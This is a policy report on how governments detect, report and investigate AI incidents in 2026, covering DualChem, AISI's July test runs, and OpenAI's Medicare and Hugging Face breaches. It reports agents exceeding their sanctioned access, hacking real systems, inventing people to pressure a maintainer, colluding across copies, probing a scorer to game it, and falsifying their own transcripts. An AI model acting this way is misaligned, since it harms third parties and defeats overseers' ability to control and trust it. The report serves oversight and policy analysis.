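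Some of this work doesn't require classified information. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a chemistry test that the company Scale AI developed with CAISI and announced in October 2026. Experts chose 600 realistic questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 models, which were right about half the time, and the best scored about 67%. The models usually answered even the questions they had flagged as potentially dangerous. They were also no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train models on them.

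A high score on such a test shows that a model knows some useful chemistry, but not that a beginner could make a weapon with its help, because the beginner would also need materials, equipment and practical skill. Judging whether a beginner could succeed requires knowledge of how real weapons programmes succeeded or failed, and most people with that knowledge work for governments.

### Homeland Security's weapons report of 2024

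The Department of Homeland Security once had an office for such questions, the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office. In his 2023 order on AI, President Biden asked the department how AI might affect chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the office wrote a 24-page report in response. It finished the report in April 2024, but the department did not publish it until June, as MeriTalk noted.

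The report's main finding was that AI could improve attackers' ability "to conceptualize and conduct" such attacks, in words that Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quotes. Getting into a laboratory was still an obstacle, but the report warned that cloud laboratories, which carry out experiments to order, might let someone develop parts of a weapon unnoticed, according to Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024). It also found that developers differed in their approach to safety and had uneven access to people who understand chemical and biological weapons, and that no overall legal framework covered the oversight of AI research. Its recommendations, as FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* reports them, included the following:

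- The government should write test questions for language models and set thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses".
- It should train model testers in real weapons threats, provided they pass background checks or obtain clearances.
- Officials should decide which chemical and biological data to keep out of public databases that AI could learn from.
- There should be a standard framework for testing models before release and reporting hazards afterwards.
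- Sellers of high-risk tools and services should check who their customers are.

The office's head, Mary Ellen Callahan, said in GZERO Media's *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat* that studying AI had made her "more sanguine" about the danger, because physically making such weapons remained hard and developers wanted to cooperate. Her office focused on chemical and biological threats, where AI was further along, while the Energy Department prepared a separate classified report on nuclear and radiological ones. She was not seeking new powers, but she hoped Congress would restore the department's security rules for chemical plants, which had lapsed in 2023.

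The report was therefore mostly advice for other people, and parts of it still hold up. DualChem closely resembles the test questions the report called for, although Scale has not announced a score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.

The office did not last long enough to follow up on this work. It had just over 250 federal employees and about twice as many contractors, according to Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS*, and Congress had failed to renew its legal authority in 2023. Callahan, who had left government by then, argued publicly in 2025 against dismantling it. *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (Coyle, 2026) reports that the 2026 Homeland Security spending law spread the office's staff, money and functions across the department, with training going to the Federal Emergency Management Agency and radiation scanners to the border service. A civil servant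 now coordinates the work, which an assistant secretary used to run. Coyle, who blogs about chemical security, thinks some of these moves make sense but expects the work to lose much of its influence. If he is right, Homeland Security has weakened the part of early warning where a security agency has most to offer, its knowledge of weapons.

### The British runs of July 2026

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, came across a threat by accident while comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI's *Incident Report* says staff ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. Staff gave the agents open internet access so the agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do.

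In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. The OpenAI model accounted for one of these runs, so Anthropic's Mythos 5, the only other model involved, must have accounted for the other nine, though AISI does not state that figure directly.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
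| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. AISI has found no resulting harm, though it says only human vigilance prevented harm in several cases.

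The percentages in the table are a poor guide to how often this would happen elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and the runs were not independent because later agents built on earlier ones' work. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But agents misbehaved even in some runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had told them not to deceive people, because AISI had not thought it necessary.

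AISI, one of the world's leading AI testing bodies, was also slow to notice. The behaviour began on 25 July, but the security team did not spot it until 28 July, when general monitoring picked up unusual data transfers. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. AISI is now tightening limits on internet access and introducing monitoring that can block such actions as they happen.

The results of any model test can also be misleading because a model may behave differently when it believes it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would after release, and the testers may pass a dangerous model. The July agents may instead have mistaken real people for part of an exercise, in which case the runs would overstate the danger from the same models in ordinary use. AISI cannot say for certain when the agents understood that they were dealing with the real world.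 It has described its evidence as mixed and intends to have METR, an independent testing organisation, review the incident.

### Intelligence on adversaries, and the FBI's view of Mythos

Testing can show what a model can do, but not who intends to use it for harm. A developer can see what a suspicious customer asks its own model, but not what the customer tells accomplices or does with another company's model. If a terrorist group runs a downloaded model on its own computer, the developer sees nothing. Intelligence agencies and police have informants, intercepted messages and seized devices, which no company can replace. In principle, this is their strongest contribution to early warning, but it is hard to judge because agencies keep both successes and failures secret. Little is public about what the United States has learned this way about foreign AI programmes. Some useful information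 can be gathered without spying. In September 2025, for example, CAISI published an evaluation of publicly downloadable models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

FedScoop's *FBI sees Anthropic’s Mythos as a law enforcement challenge* reports remarks that Todd Hemmen, an FBI deputy assistant director, made after the administration had imposed and then lifted export controls on Mythos 5. He said that Mythos had found flaws in open-source code that underlies most operating systems, security software and encryption. The FBI expects adversaries to exploit more such flaws, but it had not yet seen them do so "at scale". FedScoop adds that such tools leave investigators with more suspects, because more people would be capable of the crime. Anthropic has found that weaker models can also discover and exploit flaws, so keeping Mythos 5 from most customers will not prevent this problem.

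One official made these comments at an industry event, not in a formal assessment, and Anthropic had already announced most of what the official said about the model. The FBI added that criminals were not yet using such abilities widely, which a developer is in a poor position to know. Even so, it was Anthropic that publicly warned in November 2025 about Chinese state hackers using Claude.

### From a warning to a decision

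Early warning is weakest after the testing. CAISI gives its results to other agencies and to the developer, which may improve the model voluntarily. Officials were not blocking releases when CAISI signed its agreements in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. No published rule requires a developer to delay a release, or an official to tell the president, when a model does alarmingly well on a test. The NSA's secret threshold comes closest to such a rule, but when a model crosses it, the only result is a request for access, which leads to more testing.

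Secrecy may stop a warning from reaching the people who could use it. Under the June order, developers "may or may not" hear about the NSA's assessments of their models, Breaking Defense (2026) reports. The agency could have good reasons to keep quiet, for instance if an assessment would reveal its own hacking methods, but only the developer can fix the model. In an X post quoted by Breaking Defense, Christopher Koopman, head of the think tank Abundance Institute, complained that companies cannot see or contest the test used to label a model.

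The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The paper proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money, although adding them would take time. The proposal is sensible and would make the warnings more accurate, but it would not oblige anyone to act on them.

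Publishing findings used to be another way to get action, because Congress and customers could put pressure on a company whose model did badly. In June 2026, Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) discussed reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings, and CAISI has since stopped. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff have also been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House will tone down findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. Reporting directly to the White House might well speed up an urgent warning, but if officials there ignored it, nobody outside would know.

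### Civilian testers and secret knowledge

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, and AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Both countries have powerful intelligence services but put their main testing body in a civilian department, which suggests that most of the work does not need a security agency. A civilian body can publish more easily and hire people who lack security clearances. Companies may also be more willing to give a model to a body that doesn't hack or prosecute anyone.

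The American arrangement is less settled than the British one. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed in May 2026 over who should test models. The June order then gave the NSA the lead role in judging models' hacking ability. CAISI also relies on the Energy Department's laboratories and other agencies for knowledge of weapons.

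If the security agencies withdrew from testing altogether, CAISI would be much worse at judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and the government would lose most of its information about what adversaries intend. It would lose far less warning of unauthorised actions by AI agents. AISI's staff discovered what their agents were doing in July from a record of the traffic leaving their own computers, without secret intelligence.

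## Incident reporting: how an agency learns that something has gone wrong

Security agencies can rarely observe an AI agent the way AISI did in July. Most agents run on computers that belong to developers or their customers, so the agencies learn of trouble when somebody tells them. A reporting system has to specify what counts as an incident, who must report it, to whom and how quickly, and what the recipient may then do.

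### Ortega's incident regime

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, offers answers to most of these questions. He borrows them from American rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens because the worst AI accidents, like the worst in those fields, could kill thousands of people within months. His proposed regime would be compulsory and have three phases.

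In the first phase, before releasing a model, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. A broad claim, such as that the model poses no serious cyber threat, rests on narrower ones, such as that it can't help a technically skilled person with no security training find and exploit software flaws. Test results must support each narrow claim. After release, an incident is any event that weakens a claim in the case. If the developer has claimed that its model gives no meaningful help with attacks on infrastructure, and then finds a customer using the model for step-by-step help with an attack on an electricity substation, it must report that.

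This definition covers near misses, as the nuclear rules do. In 2024 a Connecticut nuclear plant had to report that a backup containment system had been out of action for eight hours, although no meltdown was expected. The definition should also make decisions quicker. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development asks whether an event "could plausibly lead to" serious harm, and a developer's night shift may not know whether a flood of traffic aimed at a water plant qualifies. With a national security case, the staff have done much of that thinking beforehand.

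The second phase is the emergency. The developer notifies a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering the incident, through a phone line or mailbox monitored day and night. Nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours to report an incident, depending on its severity. The first report need only describe what happened, the effects and what the developer has done so far. The agency then coordinates containment if necessary. In Ortega's worked example, a criminal uses a model to write deceptive emails to employees of the electricity grid. The developer cuts off the criminal's access and calls the agency six hours after discovering the scheme. The agency warns the grid's operators and gives the police what the developer knows about the culprit. Ortega does not explicitly give the agency the power to make a developer switch off its model.

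In the third phase, the agency finds out why the incident happened and makes developers fix the cause. It can demand records and access to the model. In the example, investigators start work 20 days after the report and discover that the criminal used a new trick to get past the model's safety filter. The agency then orders other developers to test their own filters against similar tricks. Nuclear regulators made much larger changes after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, stationing at least two inspectors at every plant.

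Ortega acknowledges several gaps. A developer could reduce the number of incidents it has to report by claiming very little in its national security case, so he suggests that the agency might review the cases and require certain broad claims. He leaves open how much evidence it takes to "weaken" a claim, what to do about open-weight models, and whether an agency would have the skill to run these investigations. He also never says which agency should have this role.

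More seriously, the regime applies only to models that developers have released to the public. Ortega says developers could in principle write national security cases for internal use too. The incidents of 2026 suggest that they would have to, because many of the agents involved were in companies' own tests.

### The Medicare portal

One of those agents was an internal OpenAI model without the usual public safeguards. On 18 June 2026 (already the 19th in Australia), it was researching medical spending for a test. It failed to get unpublished data from one Australian health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal program files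 and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file to the server.

OpenAI found no sign that the agent had opened patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But the government did not hear about the breach until 10 September, 84 days after it happened. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered it on 11 August, during a review of its agents' past behaviour. OpenAI therefore took 54 days to find the breach and another 30 to report it.

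The report was an email to a public mailbox for tips about security flaws. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, took about a day and a half to notice the email. Staff spent the following days checking that the flaw was real. On 15 September they told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, and took the portal offline. By then, 89 days had passed since the agent's visit, during which anyone else who found the flaw could have exploited it.

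The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email arrived. A minister's aide had suggested bringing in the institute "as we will get asked when they were advised". On 18 September, the security chief of Services Australia had already said he would ask OpenAI not to disclose the breach without the government's agreement.

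Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 24 September, Australian time. He complained of the delay but also said investigators would ask why government systems had failed to detect the agent, Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports. The Signals Directorate helped with the forensic work. A government taskforce was to consider whether anyone had committed a crime and whether to refer the matter to the police, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

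Parliament brought out much of what the public now knows. On 23 November, the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in response to a request from Senator Fatima Payman. A parliamentary committee also questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon says the company waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it now thinks partial information is better than none. He agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach by itself. At the time of the hearing, the government was still considering whether the hack had broken Australian law and whether to make it compulsory to report AI-related cyber incidents.

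### The visa applications

Anthropic took less time to report its agents' actions once it knew of them, but no less time to discover them. Curi and colleagues report that one of its test models submitted a US visa application through the State Department's public web form in May 2026 and 19 more in August. The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic discovered them in late September and told the department on 8 October.

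Another Claude model invented a tip about an unsolved murder and submitted it to the Philadelphia police, whose spam filter caught it. Anthropic had asked the model to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and its instructions had not prohibited submitting forms. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), an opinion piece, gives the dates the police supplied. The table compares the three cases.

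| Incident | When it happened | Time until the developer found it | Time from discovery to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 54 days | 30 days |
| False murder tip | 18 July | 72 days | 9 days |
| Visa applications | May and August | About four months for the first | One to three weeks |

In each case, most of the delay came before the developer knew about the incident. Reporting deadlines normally run from discovery, so they don't shorten this part of the delay. Under Ortega's 24-hour rule, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by 12 August, much earlier than 10 September but still 55 days after the event. Anthropic has disclosed a worse example. One of its models carried out a break-in in January 2026, which Anthropic did not find until August because an earlier automated search had missed the relevant records.

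A reporting law would therefore do more good if it also required developers to monitor their agents and review their past records, which Ortega does not discuss. Monitoring and review would be expensive, but the largest developers are already paying for some of it. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day on having AI models search its records for such incidents, and it has notified more than 100 organisations.

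### What American law requires

No general federal law requires developers to report what their AI agents do. The closest is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which gives organisations in critical industries 72 hours to tell CISA about a serious cyberattack. That duty starts only when CISA's rule takes effect, and the agency missed its October 2025 deadline to finish it. Even then, the duty will fall on the victim. If an AI agent broke into a power company, the company would have to report the attack, but it could do so only if it had detected it.

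California has gone further with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which since January 2026 has required developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires and also takes reports from the public. The office may pass reports on to the federal government. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The attorney general enforces the law, with fines of up to $1 million per violation for large developers.

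New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Illinois lawmakers also took up bills on advanced AI in 2026, so developers may have to meet several state deadlines.

These laws define reportable incidents narrowly. In California, a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights qualifies only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm qualifies if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. An incident that causes no harm qualifies only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. New York's definition is largely the same. The Medicare breach and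 the visa applications hurt nobody, so California's law almost certainly did not require anyone to report them. If it had, OpenAI would have had until 26 August to report the Medicare breach.

A bill in Congress would set a lower threshold for reporting. According to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill would cover attempts by a model to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, and the theft of model weights even if no one was hurt. Developers would report to the Commerce Department within seven days, and the department would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases. It could also share reports with intelligence agencies and law enforcement.

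The Super Intelligence Force's demand of 9 October is stricter because it requires immediate notice to the affected organisations and the public as well as to the government. According to MeriTalk (2026), Jay Clayton has since called a reporting system one of the Force's main priorities and cited the visa case as a reason to consider making reports mandatory. The system is supposed to let companies and federal agencies identify possible harms and coordinate their response.

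| Rule or proposal | Status | Deadline from discovery | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases |
| New York | Takes effect in January 2027 | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services |
| Moran's bill | Introduced in June 2026 | 7 days | Commerce Department |
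| Super Intelligence Force | Demand without a stated penalty | "Immediately" | Affected organisations, the public and the government |
| Ortega | Proposal | 24 hours | An agency he does not name |

Neither state law nor Moran's bill makes a security agency the main recipient of incident reports. That might not matter if the recipient forwards urgent reports, but the Medicare case shows how long forwarding can take. Services Australia had to confirm that the flaw was real before it called in the intelligence agency, and it rated the incident low-impact. An office that handles bank regulation or trade would probably also want to check an unfamiliar report before contacting the FBI.

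### A board to investigate afterwards

The United States used to have a body for learning from major hacks, the Cyber Safety Review Board. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and Homeland Security set it up the following year with members from government and industry. It could not compel anyone to testify or hand over documents. Even so, in 2024 it published a harsh report on Microsoft, concluding that a series of avoidable errors by the company had let Chinese hackers read American officials' email. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

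Two proposals would replace it. Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 18 November 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, the act would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA to find the causes of major incidents and recommend ways to prevent more of them. The board could not regulate anyone, and its reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability. ExecutiveGov reports that the board would publish its criteria for choosing cases and would need a majority vote to open one.

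Senator Edward Markey's rival bill would make the board independent and let it subpoena evidence. The president would appoint its five members and the Senate would confirm them. The board would publish its findings and run a voluntary system for anonymised reports of near misses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*.

Either law would make the board harder to abolish than its predecessor, which existed only by presidential order. Markey's version looks stronger for AI incidents, since the developer usually holds most of the evidence. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* reports critics' complaint that AI companies largely investigate and report on their own breaches.

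Neither bill is likely to become law soon. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses, including Moran's. A bill introduced in mid-November would have to move exceptionally fast to pass in time. Supporters can reintroduce all three bills in the new Congress, but Luttrell, who announced in 2025 that he would not seek re-election, will not be there.

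### Will companies be candid with people who can prosecute them?

An incident report may give the government evidence against the developer that files it. The Force's statement on the visa applications also told companies to "fully cooperate with federal and state law enforcement authorities". Clayton wants a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with the same developers he holds responsible for what their products do. One of the Force's leaders chairs the FTC, which is already investigating AI companies. A company's lawyers might well advise it to say as little as possible.

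Fear of punishment could also stop a company from looking for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it chose to search its old records, and Anthropic found the incident involving visa applications the same way. If every discovery triggers a 24-hour reporting deadline and perhaps a criminal investigation, a company that searches less thoroughly will have less to report.

Aviation deals with this by separating accident investigation from punishment. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but cannot make rules or impose penalties, which is the job of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Federal law also keeps the board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. Pilots can report smaller errors to a confidential system run by NASA, which removes their names. The FAA does not use these reports to punish people, and it generally waives the penalty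 for an accidental violation that a pilot reported within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and airlines must report accidents immediately.

The ROOT CAUSE Act borrows aviation's investigating board, and Markey's bill borrows both the board and the confidential reports. Ortega also draws on aviation but does not separate investigation from regulation. His agency would investigate an incident and then issue binding orders based on its findings. This would speed up safety fixes, but a developer's engineers would know that their answers might lead directly to new rules for their employer.

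Some features of aviation's system would be hard to copy for AI. Confidential reporting works for pilots because there are so many of them. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, and anyone in the industry could probably guess which one had written an anonymous report about a thousand agents escaping from a test. Aviation also has a clear rule that the safety board hands the lead to the FBI when a crash is deliberate. After an attack by an AI agent, it may take weeks to establish whether anybody instructed it to attack, and until then investigators have to treat the developer's records as possible evidence of a crime.

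The events of 2026 give the objection only limited support. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed embarrassing incidents that nobody else had noticed, and both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome compulsory reporting. OpenAI said its disclosure was delayed because it was checking the facts, but if it had also feared prosecution, it probably would not have told a parliamentary committee. The threat of prosecution can also encourage disclosure. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of crimes that included obstructing an FTC investigation by concealing a data breach.

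A sensible compromise would require developers to report the basic facts quickly to an agency that can warn the victims, and would protect what their engineers later tell a separate safety board. The 2022 law on critical infrastructure contains a version of this. If regulators learn something only from a company's report of an attack to CISA, they generally may not use it to punish the company, but prosecutors may use it to pursue the hackers. That works because the company making the report is the victim. When a developer reports that its own agent has broken into someone else's network, prosecutors may want to investigate the same company that needs protection to speak freely.

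## Investigation: what the Hugging Face breach showed

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face soon worked out that an AI agent had attacked it but did not know whose. OpenAI was running the agents in tests and was unaware that they had attacked anyone. Attributing the attack to OpenAI's agents was largely a matter of combining the two companies' evidence. The US plan for cyber incidents gives the job of attribution to the FBI, but here the companies did it themselves.

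### How investigators trace an AI agent

Attribution usually starts on the victim's network, where logs record which files the intruder opened, which accounts it used and which internet addresses it connected from. Those accounts and addresses seldom lead straight to the attacker. An address may belong to a rented server or to another victim's machine that the attacker is using as a relay, and an account may belong to someone whose password has leaked. So investigators ask the company that runs each service who opened the account, who paid for it and where that person logged in from. The answer may lead to another server, and they repeat the process until they reach the attacker's own computer. They then have to connect that computer with a person or organisation.

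With an AI agent, investigators also need to know which model was running, who was operating it and whether the operator told it to attack. The name of the model is not enough to identify the operator, because thousands of customers may use the same one. Analysts often guess where human hackers live from their working hours or the language of their notes, but an agent can work at any hour and write in any language.

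Most of the best models run on their developers' own servers, so the developer usually has the records that answer these questions.

| Question | Evidence | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Logs of its actions on the network | Victim |
| Where did it connect from? | Account, payment and connection records | Hosting companies and other online services |
| Who was operating it? | Customer accounts and records of internal tests | Developer |
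| Did anyone tell it to attack? | Prompts (the instructions it received) and transcripts of its reasoning | Developer |
| If nobody did, why did it attack? | Model versions and training records | Developer |

The last question takes longest to answer. According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators should find out whether an agent tried to deceive people, whether copies of a model colluded, and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. But if a thief runs a stolen model on a private server, investigators have to get the evidence from the thief.

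### From the first probing to the match

The main events are as follows. Most of the dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 May | OpenAI's agents use other people's Hugging Face accounts to look for a file and, according to outside researchers, to probe the site |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices agents leaving one another messages and getting onto the internet without permission |
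| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, which staff trace to a hacking test; they advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal software service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack with its own agents |
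| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report; METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

OpenAI therefore had several warnings before the attack, but no one connected them. The leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not realise how much the agents had been communicating, although another team had seen some of these communications in May.

During the attack, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system but said the company did not know which model the system used. Hugging Face staff used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. They first tried commercial models, but safety filters blocked requests full of real attack code, so they switched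 to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model they could run themselves. FBI investigators could face the same problem unless they have a suitable model ready.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems led its staff to an outside account where agents had been storing files. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files and called Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials because the attacker had taken them. Hugging Face's investigation had found the same storage account and the network name of one of OpenAI's servers.

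This was quick, coming nine days after the attack began, but it was partly due to luck. The activity that triggered the alert on 19 July was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone that weekend, the company might have taken much longer to discover what they had done elsewhere.

### What the FBI is known to have done

Hugging Face said on 16 July that it had reported the attack to "law enforcement agencies", without naming them. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* (Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, Reuters, 24 July) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that Hugging Face had called the FBI before OpenAI got in touch about the hack. The FBI therefore knew by about 20 July, and probably by 16 July. *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) also reports that Hugging Face alerted the FBI.

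The FBI declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether the bureau had opened an investigation. The FBI does not appear to have announced any step since. After OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

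There is no public evidence that the FBI helped with the attribution, and both companies explain the match without any role for the bureau. But the FBI often says nothing about its investigations, so its silence is weak evidence that it did nothing. It also had little time, because the companies answered the main question within a week of the end of the attack.

### What the other investigations found

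Hugging Face could establish what the attacker had accessed, and OpenAI could reconstruct the agents' route and, from its records of their reasoning, their motives. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the test contained 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which none of its models had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents rarely gave up on a task, even when it seemed impossible, and some looked for ways to cheat.

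*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

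Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, whereas OpenAI had emphasised agents looking up solutions online. The agents had already found a way to produce the right answers without the hacking, but expected the scorer to check how they had got them. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores. Hugging Face could hardly have guessed any of this from its own logs, and an investigator who saw only those logs might reasonably have suspected a spy or a competitor.

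Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but people at OpenAI chose to test them with reduced safeguards. An investigation should establish both facts, because the people who made that choice may bear some responsibility. Some experts object to describing the attack as something the agents did by themselves. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, pointed out in KTVU's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* that switching off safeguards is a human decision.

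The independent investigation depended heavily on OpenAI's goodwill. The three researchers spent six days at the company and worked from data it gave them. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Their praise of OpenAI's openness seems sincere, and the company gave them fuller data when they pointed out gaps. But they also admit that some of their editorial decisions took account of the risk that developers would stop inviting outsiders in, which the FBI would not have to worry about.

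The transcripts were not fully reliable. Agents looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions because they expected the scorer to read them. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Investigators should therefore check a developer's transcripts against records the agents could not access, such as the victim's logs.

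There was also too much evidence for the researchers to read themselves, so they had to leave much of it to AI agents that were often unreliable. The investigation covered less than three weeks of activity but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, equal to 4% of CAISI's annual budget. Even an agency with full legal power to demand the records would need the money and staff to analyze them.

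Both August reports were incomplete. Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* says that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers as early as 13 May. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were probing the network for a way in, though nothing suggests that they succeeded. OpenAI had disclosed that an agent used a Hugging Face token on 13 May, but the researchers said the probing went beyond what OpenAI had reported. The probing also fell outside the dates that OpenAI had set for Wijk and colleagues.

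Two outside experts agreed that the activity fitted OpenAI's agents. One of them, Tom Hegel of the security company SentinelOne, said it matched their known behaviour "to a tee". Outsiders can therefore sometimes recognise an agent without the developer's records, at least when they have an earlier case for comparison. The other expert works for the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group that had already found malicious activity by OpenAI's agents at RubyGems, a library of software packages. According to two people who spoke to Reuters, OpenAI's staff realised that their agents were responsible only after the group found the activity, so a developer can be willing to cooperate and still not know what there is to report.

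### What subpoenas and warrants add

A private investigator must rely on people agreeing to help, but prosecutors can use a grand jury subpoena to demand documents or testimony, usually without asking a judge first. Companies in the United States, unlike individuals, cannot refuse to hand over documents on the ground that the contents would incriminate them. With a search warrant, agents can take the evidence without waiting for the company to produce it, but a judge must first find probable cause to expect evidence of a crime.

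Investigators can also order online services to preserve an account's existing records for 90 days, and renew the order for another 90, while they seek permission to read them. Quick preservation can be urgent with AI agents. Hugging Face's attackers worked from many temporary computing environments, and records of such environments may not last long. A company cleaning up after an attack may also destroy evidence by accident. OpenAI wiped and rebuilt compromised machines in July, although it preserved some of the files it found.

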